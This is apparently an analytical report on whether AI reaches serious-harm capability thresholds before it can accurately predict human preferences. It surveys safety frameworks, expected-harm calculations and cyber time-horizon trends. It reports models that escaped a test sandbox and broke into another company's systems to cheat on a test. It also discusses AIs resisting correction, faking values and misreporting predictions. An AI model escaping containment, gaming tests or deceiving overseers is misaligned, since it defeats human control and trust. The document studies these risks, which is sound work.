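# Comparing capability thresholds for serious harm and for accurate human preference modeling

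## The question: could AI become dangerous before it can predict what people want?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are getting better at work that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They are also getting better at predicting human preferences, such as which of two answers a reader would choose, how a country's residents would respond to a survey question, or what substitute a particular customer would accept. Researchers mostly study these abilities separately, using different tests and units. Comparing them requires defining a level of ability for each and finding a way to tell which level AI reaches first.

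A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which something new becomes possible. The harm threshold is the level at which AI makes a defined serious harm feasible for a defined actor, such as a novice working alone. The preference threshold is the level at which AI predicts human preferences accurately enough for a defined use. H and P are the dates on which AI crosses the harm and preference thresholds, respectively. If H comes before P, there is an interval of length P − H in which AI can help do serious harm but can't yet predict people's wishes reliably enough for the defined use.

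The evidence may also show no clear order. The estimates of H and P may be so rough that they overlap. Or the order may depend on how the thresholds are defined, since neither is a single point. AI might learn to pick the more helpful of two emails well before it can help a novice do anything dangerous, but learn to predict an individual patient's treatment choices only long afterwards. Someone who chooses the thresholds after seeing the data can therefore get almost any order.

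### Reward models, uplift and scaling

Developers work on preferences mainly through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then have it write two or more responses to the same request and ask people which is better. They use these comparisons to train another model, the reward model (also called a preference model), which takes a request and a response and outputs a number. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its responses get higher numbers.

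The number means nothing alone; only differences count. In the usual formulation, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training moves the scores so that the choices people really made come out as probable. A reward model is thus a predictor, and it can be right or wrong about people in the same way that a weather model can be right or wrong about rain. What it approximates is the preferences of human adults, as *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* points out, and not the inborn drives from which those preferences grew. More narrowly still, it approximates the preferences of the adults who did the comparing, on the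 requests they happened to see.

Developers commonly build a reward model out of a language model, replacing the part that outputs words with a part that outputs a score. The reward model therefore gets much of its knowledge about people from the same general training that teaches language models to write software and explain biology. Investment in this training improves both the ability to predict what people want and the skills that could make AI dangerous, which is one reason it is hard to guess from first principles which threshold AI will reach first.

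On the harm side, the central term is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with other available tools, such as the internet. If novices complete 20% of the steps in a task with a search engine and 35% with an AI system, the uplift is 15 percentage points. An AI system can produce a lot of alarming material and still provide no uplift if its users could have found that material without it.

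An ability scales with a quantity when it increases in a regular way as that quantity grows. Researchers usually look at model size (the number of adjustable parameters), the amount of training data, and the computation used in training. For a standard language model, the first two roughly determine the third, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 operations.

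Release date is a different sort of axis from computing power, because models don't improve just because time passes. A trend over time combines the effects of bigger models, better algorithms, cleaner data and better tools around the model. Two abilities that need the same computing power may still arrive years apart if developers work hard on one and neglect the other. So harm could come first by release date without coming first by computing power.

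### Why the order seemed to matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the ordering problem its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 12 treats limits on what an AI can do as a short-term measure and says that its designers will eventually have to choose its motives. Bostrom uses the term "value-loading problem" for the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. Part of the difficulty is timing. In a passage from the start of the chapter, quoted in *Superintelligence 20* (notes for an online reading group on the book), Bostrom writes that an unintelligent agent "might lack the capability to understand or even represent any humanly meaningful value", while a superintelligent one may "resist our attempt to meddle with its motivation system".

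So the designers must install the values after the AI can represent what people value and before it can stop them from changing its goals. The reading-group notes suggest that they can't simply leave the machine off until it is clever enough, because the AI presumably gets its concepts by interacting with the world, so it has to be running, and pursuing something, while it learns. In motivational scaffolding, one of the methods Bostrom considers, designers give the AI temporary goals, let it develop sophisticated concepts, and then swap in the goals they really wanted. This works only if the AI develops those concepts before it gains the power to prevent the swap.

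Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom grants that a superintelligence may well understand that its makers meant something else and carry on anyway. Readers still dispute how much understanding he expected from AI that falls short of superintelligence, which is the question that matters for timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also thought the stakes were high. In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays from Edge, he ranked value loading as the most important issue in the subject of superintelligence.

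The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had the difficulty backwards. In a response reproduced in the reading-group notes, Davis calls an understanding of contemporary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom credits the future AI with great powers of social manipulation, and Davis replies that a master manipulator would need a good grasp of what people consider moral. This is a strong point about manipulation, but whether an AI must understand people before it becomes dangerous depends on the kind of harm. To talk people out of their savings, an AI needs some model of what they want, but it can find a flaw in a server's software without one.

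The following year, Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) separated the timing question from the others. Sotala, who had written for MIRI, was partly conceding a point to a critic, Richard Loosemore. Loosemore had attacked a stock thought experiment in which programmers tell an AI to maximize human happiness and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore said an AI that ignored so much context would have failed at far simpler requests long before. Sotala agreed, but defended a weaker claim, that human values are harder to learn and internalize than most other concepts, and listed several possibilities that would support it if true.

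The hard take-off thesis holds that an AI might become intelligent so unexpectedly fast that it escapes human control before people have finished teaching it their values. Sotala compares this to a toddler who somehow turns into a super-genius but keeps a toddler's morality. The thesis requires only that teaching values takes longer than the rise in ability, even if values are not especially hard to learn. Sotala did not give the scenario a probability, and was by then fairly hopeful that capable people who took the problem seriously would "probably be able to crack it". Language models have since improved more gradually than in the scenario, over years of public use that left a good deal of time for teaching, but this is weak evidence about how fast later stages will go.

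Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defended a much more optimistic view in an essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and in a journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. Goertzel's value learning thesis has conditions, and they carry much of the weight:

- The system's general intelligence rises from below the human level to the human level over some period of time.
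- People teach it human values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, in real interactions and not only in the abstract.
- It has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.

Goertzel concludes that such a system will very likely act on human values by the time it reaches the human level. Human values are connected in complicated ways, so a learner with limited resources will find it easier to have them than to fake them. Similarly, liars find that a set of lies gets hard to maintain, and people who live in a foreign culture for a long time often end up adopting it sincerely. Goertzel allows that this may hold more for some designs than for others.

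The first condition more or less assumes no hard take-off, so Goertzel and Sotala contradict each other less directly than it may seem. They disagree about what happens after successful teaching. Sotala contrasts Goertzel's thesis with another on the list, the "degrees of freedom" thesis, which holds that an AI might learn human-like values, show them in every test, and still extend them at a higher level of intelligence in ways that most people would reject. The condition about spare computing power also looks more doubtful now than it did then. A modern language model can play many characters from one set of parameters, which suggests that pretending may take little computing power.

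Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, made the boldest claim about which comes first in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, quotes the main steps from the essay's section "Values are easy to learn". The essay argues that values "cannot be very complex", because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them and children have to be able to learn them within a few years. In science and technology, by contrast, a division of labour lets knowledge grow far beyond what any one person holds. The essay also says that language models could already judge the morality of complex actions, and that an AI that learns morality first "will want to help us ensure it stays moral" as it becomes more powerful. Matthew Barnett drew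 a related lesson from GPT-4 in the same year.

Pope stated the conclusion most concisely in a comment under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical response by Nate Soares of MIRI. Pope wrote that values are easy for a model to learn and connect to its decisions, so any natural progression in learning ability produces an aligned AI, one that acts on human values, before it produces an AI that could destroy civilization by itself.

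The argument from children offers some evidence but doesn't settle the question. Children may be born with abilities that a machine lacks. Sotala had already proposed that inborn empathy gives people information about values that nobody can get by observing from outside. Values are surely simpler than the whole of science, but an AI may need only one narrow skill to reach a harm threshold. The fair comparison is therefore between learning what people value and learning that skill.

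The harms in these older arguments are mostly different from those researchers now measure. Bostrom and Sotala had in mind an AI that resists correction or escapes control, and Belrose and Pope had in mind one that could end civilization unaided. Current tests of cyberattack and biological capability largely concern what a person could do with AI's help, and AI may be able to give that help much earlier than it could cause the older harms. If tests showed that AI could help a criminal attack a hospital network before it could predict patients' wishes, Belrose and Pope could accept the finding without giving up their claim.

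### Predicting, reporting and acting

An AI system that always predicts correctly what people want may still report it dishonestly or act against it. Suppose a system that books travel correctly predicts from a client's history that the client would prefer the morning train. When the client asks which train would suit best, the system may report that prediction, or it may name another train because its developers trained it to promote a partner company. It then acts by buying a ticket, which may or may not be for the morning train.

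Arguments about which threshold comes first tend to blur the difference between predicting what people want and acting on it. Davis finds it "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting an AI to follow a morality it already understands, which treats the step from prediction to action as nearly effortless. Belrose and Pope offer evidence that language models can make moral judgments on request, and draw a conclusion about what more powerful models will do. Soares objected that nobody had ever disputed that AI would work out what people want, and that the dispute was over whether it would care. Pope answered that their point had been about how easily values become part of a model's decisions. Goertzel's thesis is explicitly about how AI will act.

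Sotala gives a human example of the gap. An acquaintance high on the psychopathy spectrum believed until a rather late age that people who cried or showed anguish were doing so deliberately to win sympathy. This person was still socially successful, even charismatic, and predicted others well enough for daily life by treating everyone as a player in a manipulative game. The predictions worked even though the explanation behind them was wrong and the person lacked ordinary concern for others. We can also expect a model with the wrong explanation to fail somewhere, most likely in situations unlike those it learned from.

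A model's reports can also differ from its actions. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "values" to mean the criteria that determine which plans a model pursues, and observes that what the model says need not reflect them. Training is very good at producing whatever verbal behavior the trainers reward. Carlsmith treats it as common ground that sufficiently sophisticated models will understand human morality in detail. For him, the open question is how that understanding relates to their plans.

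*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) put moral questions to large language models (LLMs) and recorded which option they chose. Most models chose the common-sense answer where there was one, as with stopping for a pedestrian, and showed uncertainty where there was none, as with telling a white lie. A few large commercial models shared clear preferences even in the ambiguous cases. Because the study recorded only the models' stated choices, it does not settle whether a model could predict how a given population divides over white lies, or whether a model handling someone's correspondence would tell one.

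Measurements of preference modeling mainly test prediction. Researchers collect a record of what people chose or answered, have a model guess it, and measure how often the guess is right or how far off it is. But they can read the guess only from the model's output, so the score also depends on whether the model reports its best guess. A model trained to stay neutral on politics may decline to guess how a party's voters would answer a question, even if it could guess well, and its low score would then understate its ability. To test action, researchers have to give the model something to do and watch what it does.

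## Defining serious harm as a threshold

Anyone who wants a date for H has to make several decisions before running any tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the problem using gates and ladders. An actor who reaches the gate can cause the harm, and the gate's height represents how difficult that is. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as money, expertise, equipment and contacts. A state laboratory already has most of its ladder, while a novice has only a few rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore bring the laboratory to the gate and leave the novice far below it. A harm that is more difficult to cause may still be less severe.

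### Which harm, and how large

Two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, come closest to setting an agreed size for serious harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) summarizes the laws' shared definition of catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law counts the harm from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not qualify, even though they total $1 billion.

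These figures describe an outcome but do not specify which ability, used by whom, would make it likely enough to worry about. Companies decide this in their own safety frameworks, and California penalizes a developer only for failing to follow its own framework.

The size of harm chosen as the threshold can move H by years. The main companies wrote their biological thresholds with mass-casualty attacks in mind, and the highest of these thresholds concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of that highest threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends working backwards from the most severe plausible outcomes, using past disasters such as the NotPetya malware as a guide. The developer would then state what skills, tools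 and resources an attacker would need, and which kinds of vulnerability count.

### Whose hands, and against what defenses

Developers differ widely in how precisely they describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every such description in the safety policies of twelve companies. Magic, a coding start-up, gave the most concrete one. It describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon names a moderately skilled actor for cyberattacks. Other policies use phrases like "well-resourced" without a figure, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor for either cyber or biological harm.

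Zhang objects that companies promise realistic tests without clearly specifying the attacker, and a test can only be realistic relative to a particular attacker. He proposes fixing six of the attacker's attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. This seems right, and it also stops anyone from choosing the attacker after seeing the results.

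The attacker may also be the AI system itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI now plans for severe cyber harm from both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. The capability threshold is higher for an AI acting alone than for one helping an expert, because no person is there to correct a failed step.

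Whether an attack causes serious harm also depends on the target's defenses. An attack that works on a small firm with outdated software may fail against a bank, so OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened targets" from hardened critical systems. Defenses also change. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. If defenders patch faster than attackers improve, a model that could do serious harm to the networks of 2026 may do little harm to those of 2028. A definition of H therefore needs to specify the date of the defenses as well as the date of the model.

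### Safeguards, comparison tools and success rate

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Whether a model has crossed the threshold is therefore judged without counting its safeguards, and a second assessment determines whether those safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

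Members of the public with ordinary accounts get much less cyber help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than the model could give. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached Critical, the company's highest level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI released it broadly, having judged its protections sufficient and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions (*Safety overview*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

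H is better defined by a model's ability with safeguards off, because the comparison with P concerns what AI can do. Safeguards affect whether the harm actually happens. This distinction matters little in practice for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model.

Uplift also needs a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its lower biological threshold, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind also considers what rival public models can already do, since a model that adds little to them adds little risk. That may be reasonable for one release, but it would be a mistake to define H this way, because a long series of models, each slightly better than the last, could go from harmless to very dangerous without any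 single model adding much.

The last choice is the success rate. If an attack works 5% of the time, someone with five independent tries has a 23% chance of at least one success, and someone with a hundred has a 99% chance. A 5% rate may be enough for a criminal gang that can attack hundreds of companies, but it is not enough for an attacker who will be caught after one failure. Zhang raises the same problem for test design, asking whether five attempts or a hundred better match the attacker's time and money.

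### What the three companies have written down

Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter. In September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra by version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. By then it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date back to 2023. Google DeepMind listed version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, as the newest in July. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached version 3.2 by April 2026.

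The table paraphrases the thresholds. For Google DeepMind, it uses version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, because Anterola and colleagues compare that wording. Version 3.1 adds an earlier warning tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for biological and related risks but not for cyber. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about.

| Company | Cyber threshold | Biological threshold |
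|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, lower level ("High") | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, upper level ("Critical") | Without human intervention, the model develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
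| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | The model gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, lower level | None | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, upper level | None | The model significantly helps actors such as expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

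The three companies set similar lower biological thresholds, which describe a person with modest training or resources getting substantial help with a known kind of weapon. They agree less on cyber thresholds. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

Even where the wording is similar, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that, on a literal reading, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel biological and chemical weapons, which is what the upper threshold describes. It rejected that reading as too far from the risk it had in mind, judged the threshold uncrossed, and said it would probably revise the text. H for the upper biological threshold has either passed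 some time ago or not arrived, depending on how one reads "significantly help".

Companies also act before they are sure. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology in 2025 although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, and Anthropic's declaration for its lower threshold, made for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was also provisional. For Astra, OpenAI made both precautionary and definite announcements. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and about three and a half weeks later the company concluded that Astra had reached it. Acting early as a precaution is reasonable, but a precautionary announcement gives only an early bound on H. A comparison of H with P should therefore treat precautionary and definite announcements differently, and should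 keep the same threshold wording even when the company rewrites it.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to translate the companies' wording into a single quantity. For each type of attack they multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this for a world with the AI model and again for a world without AI, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences across all types of attack.

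Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises by $25 million to $45 million. Either change alone would have added only $10 million. Because the effects multiply, a model that increases both the number of attempts and their success rate adds more harm than the sum of what each increase would add alone.

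A final factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues set it to 1 for a public API, which lets any customer's software use the model. It is lower when the developer screens customers, and can exceed 1 for open weights. If screening lowered the factor to 0.1, the $25 million in the example would fall to $2.5 million.

For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the method gives roughly $67.9 billion of additional cyber harm a year under public access. To bring that below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

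Two of the inputs rest on data. The first is the baseline of about $500 billion in cyber harm a year worldwide (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), which other researchers estimated from victim surveys in Britain and the United States and from spending on cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound, because many victims never report. The second is the models' performance on a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers can watch an attack from start to finish.

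The authors state that the rest is assumption. They chose how to divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, adjusting the parts until they added up. They also chose how much AI raises the number of attempts and the success rate for each type, and how far each kind of release reduces exposure. They assumed that AI gives defenders no benefit. That assumption matters most for phishing and other common crime, where they think defensive AI is most mature. These crimes account for 73% of the total, and if defensive AI cancelled that entire share, about $18 billion would remain.

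Anterola and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure, but they defend one strong conclusion, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion in harm across the whole range of baselines. That threshold is very low relative to the baselines. AI would reach it by raising total cyber harm by 0.2% against a baseline of $500 billion, or by 1% against the lowest baseline. The legal figure also refers to one incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, as they acknowledge. The result is decent evidence that capable models would increase cybercrime, but it is much less useful for judging when AI makes a single billion-dollar attack feasible, which is the more natural meaning of a harm threshold.

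The same ability can cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much expected harm it adds. For example, a model that can break into the networks of reasonably well-defended companies without help would satisfy OpenAI's High level. Suppose the gangs that attack such companies already cause $300 million of harm a year, and are held back mainly by the work of negotiating ransoms and laundering the money. If the model raises that harm to $340 million, and "severe" means $1 billion, it has not crossed Google DeepMind's threshold. The same model could cross it later if somebody found an easier way to launder money.

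A threshold based on harm is closer to what people care about, but the date it is crossed depends on the economics of crime as well as on AI. A threshold based on ability is easier to date because a test can show whether AI has crossed it. It is also more like the prediction tests used for preferences. This makes it better for comparing H with P, as long as readers don't treat it as an estimate of damage.

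The gap between frameworks affected how two models were handled in April 2026. OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and introduced the safeguards that go with that level. Mythos Preview did better on the same cyber range, and Anterola and colleagues judged that it also met OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic still withheld the model from the general public because of its cyber abilities, as Zhang notes. Without a written threshold, however, outsiders had no stated standard against which to check that decision.

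### Why biology gets no number

The same formula applies in principle to biological attacks, with harm counted in casualties to avoid putting a monetary value on lives. Anterola and colleagues set up this calculation but declined to produce a result.

Their main reason is that they could not observe any of the three terms. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties per success are hypothetical. Cybercrime researchers can correct bad guesses against breach reports and victim surveys. Biosecurity experts can give careful estimates with honest ranges, but they have no record of past attacks to test them against.

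Tests of AI models don't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues found no test that still had room for higher scores, that outsiders had validated, and that covered the whole process from planning to execution. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. Researchers have few agreed tests for the stages that depend on materials and practiced laboratory skill, where most attempts would probably fail. Controlled laboratory trials with human participants come closer, but companies and researchers have run few of them and have not standardized the method.

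Google DeepMind likewise calls its harm estimates for these weapons highly uncertain in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report, citing a lack of historical and empirical data, but still uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritize. The two positions are compatible, since a rough estimate can be good enough for ranking dangers but not for setting a threshold that an auditor could enforce.

Anterola and colleagues describe a biological threshold that might be usable. It could apply when, in simulations built from expert estimates, AI roughly doubles an attacker's chance of success by helping with the physically difficult stages. Until someone collects those estimates, the date of H for biology rests mainly on trials of parts of the process and on judgment about the rest.

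### Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Most serious attacks need several things to go right in a row. If each step has some probability of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the probability of the whole attack is the product of those probabilities. For five necessary steps at 80% each, this is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. At 95% per step it is 77%. The model has improved by 15 percentage points on each step, and the attack has gone from usually failing to usually working.

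| Success per step | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | less than 0.001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

In a five-step attack, raising each step's success rate by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the overall success rate when each step succeeds 50% of the time, but about 3.3 points when each succeeds 90% of the time. For attacks with more steps, the overall rate stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply. Someone who tracks only completed attacks will see years of almost no successes followed by a rapid climb, even if the underlying skill improved at a constant pace. Someone who had tracked the separate steps could have anticipated the climb.

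The calculation also shows why improving one step may make little difference. If four steps succeed 99% of the time and the fifth only 5%, the whole attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, and perfecting the first four would barely help. This is the usual argument that AI's knowledge of biology has so far added less danger than its test scores suggest, because the hands-on stages still hold attackers back. A difficult stage offers less protection if there are other ways to complete it. With two independent methods that each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are already weakening the physical barriers, so they consider this protection temporary.

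One proposal would set the lowest threshold for cyberattacks at the point where a model's success rate on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network becomes distinguishable from zero, under a fixed computing budget. Two models announced in April 2026 were the first to complete that attack. The definition has to include the budget because success rises with the computing that testers allow, so a model that fails every attempt on a small budget may succeed on a larger one.

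The proposal requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to lie above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. The interval that Anterola and colleagues chose, known as Clopper–Pearson, doesn't prevent this, because its lower end is above zero as soon as a single attempt succeeds. One success in ten gives a lower limit of about 0.3%. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and a model's chance of crossing the threshold grows with the number of attempts testers make. Requiring the lower limit to exceed some positive rate, such as 5%, would fix this, but someone would then have to defend that rate, which Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid by starting from zero.

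## Measuring progress in cyberattack capability

The number of completed attacks stays at zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, so researchers who want earlier warning also test models on smaller parts of an attack. Most of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag" that proves it got in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has built a large collection of them. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

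A success rate such as 73% is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. A time horizon converts success rates into hours of skilled human work, so models released years apart can be compared in the same unit.

### Estimating a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Getting from a pile of tasks to a trend takes five steps:

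1. Testers time people with relevant expertise on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time.
2. They run each model on every task, preferably more than once, with a limit on how many tokens it may use.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.
5. They do this for the best model of each period and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. The slope gives the doubling time.

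The curve usually has the same S shape as the reward-model formula, with the logarithms of task lengths in place of scores. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and 20% of the time on four-hour tasks. A smaller b flattens the curve and pushes the 80% horizon further below the 50% one. As for the trend, a horizon that rises from 15 minutes to two hours in a year has doubled three times, so its doubling time is four months.

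AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. This means the model should solve about four in five cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones in AISI's collection. The 16 minutes refers to the expert's time, not the model's running time. The model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes, since AI fails at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily completes others that they find hard.

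### How quickly cyber horizons have doubled

In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

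The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The limited data on long tasks is a bigger weakness. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the curve has almost no downward slope to fit, and AISI can't tell whether the model would begin to fail at 15 hours or at 50. Because of this saturation, AISI's narrow tasks are no longer much use for measuring how far the newest models have advanced. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly to delay this problem, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

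Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the offensive cyber capabilities of AI models using 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The firm estimated that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% time horizons of about three hours with two million tokens.

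*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) summarizes a forerunner of that study from June 2025. The forerunner found a similar doubling time, about five months, but its best horizon was only six minutes. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, or more than two years at Lyptus's pace, yet the two sets of models are only about eight months apart. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Peters ran each task once, relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, and took all the longer tasks from hacking competitions. The level of a horizon therefore seems much less reliable than its growth rate, and a harm threshold defined as "an eight-hour cyber horizon" would need to specify which test to use.

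METR's measurements, mostly on software tasks, provide a check from a related skill. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR uses different tasks from AISI and Lyptus, so a few odd cyber tasks are unlikely to explain the fast growth. However, all three groups use the same method, so their results share its faults.

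| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

One fault of time horizons is that some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are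 tenfold increases. Earlier horizons may have grown faster partly because models were crossing this flat stretch, but the latest horizons are hours long, so the flat stretch can't explain the most recent growth.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than benchmarks. At the 80% level, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. That comparison concerns AI research, where people often disagree about whether work is good. METR had a similar problem when it asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An intruder generally knows whether an attempt has worked, so the gap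 between benchmark and real-world performance is probably smaller for cyberattacks than in Naam's comparison, though it may not be zero.

### What a larger computing budget changes

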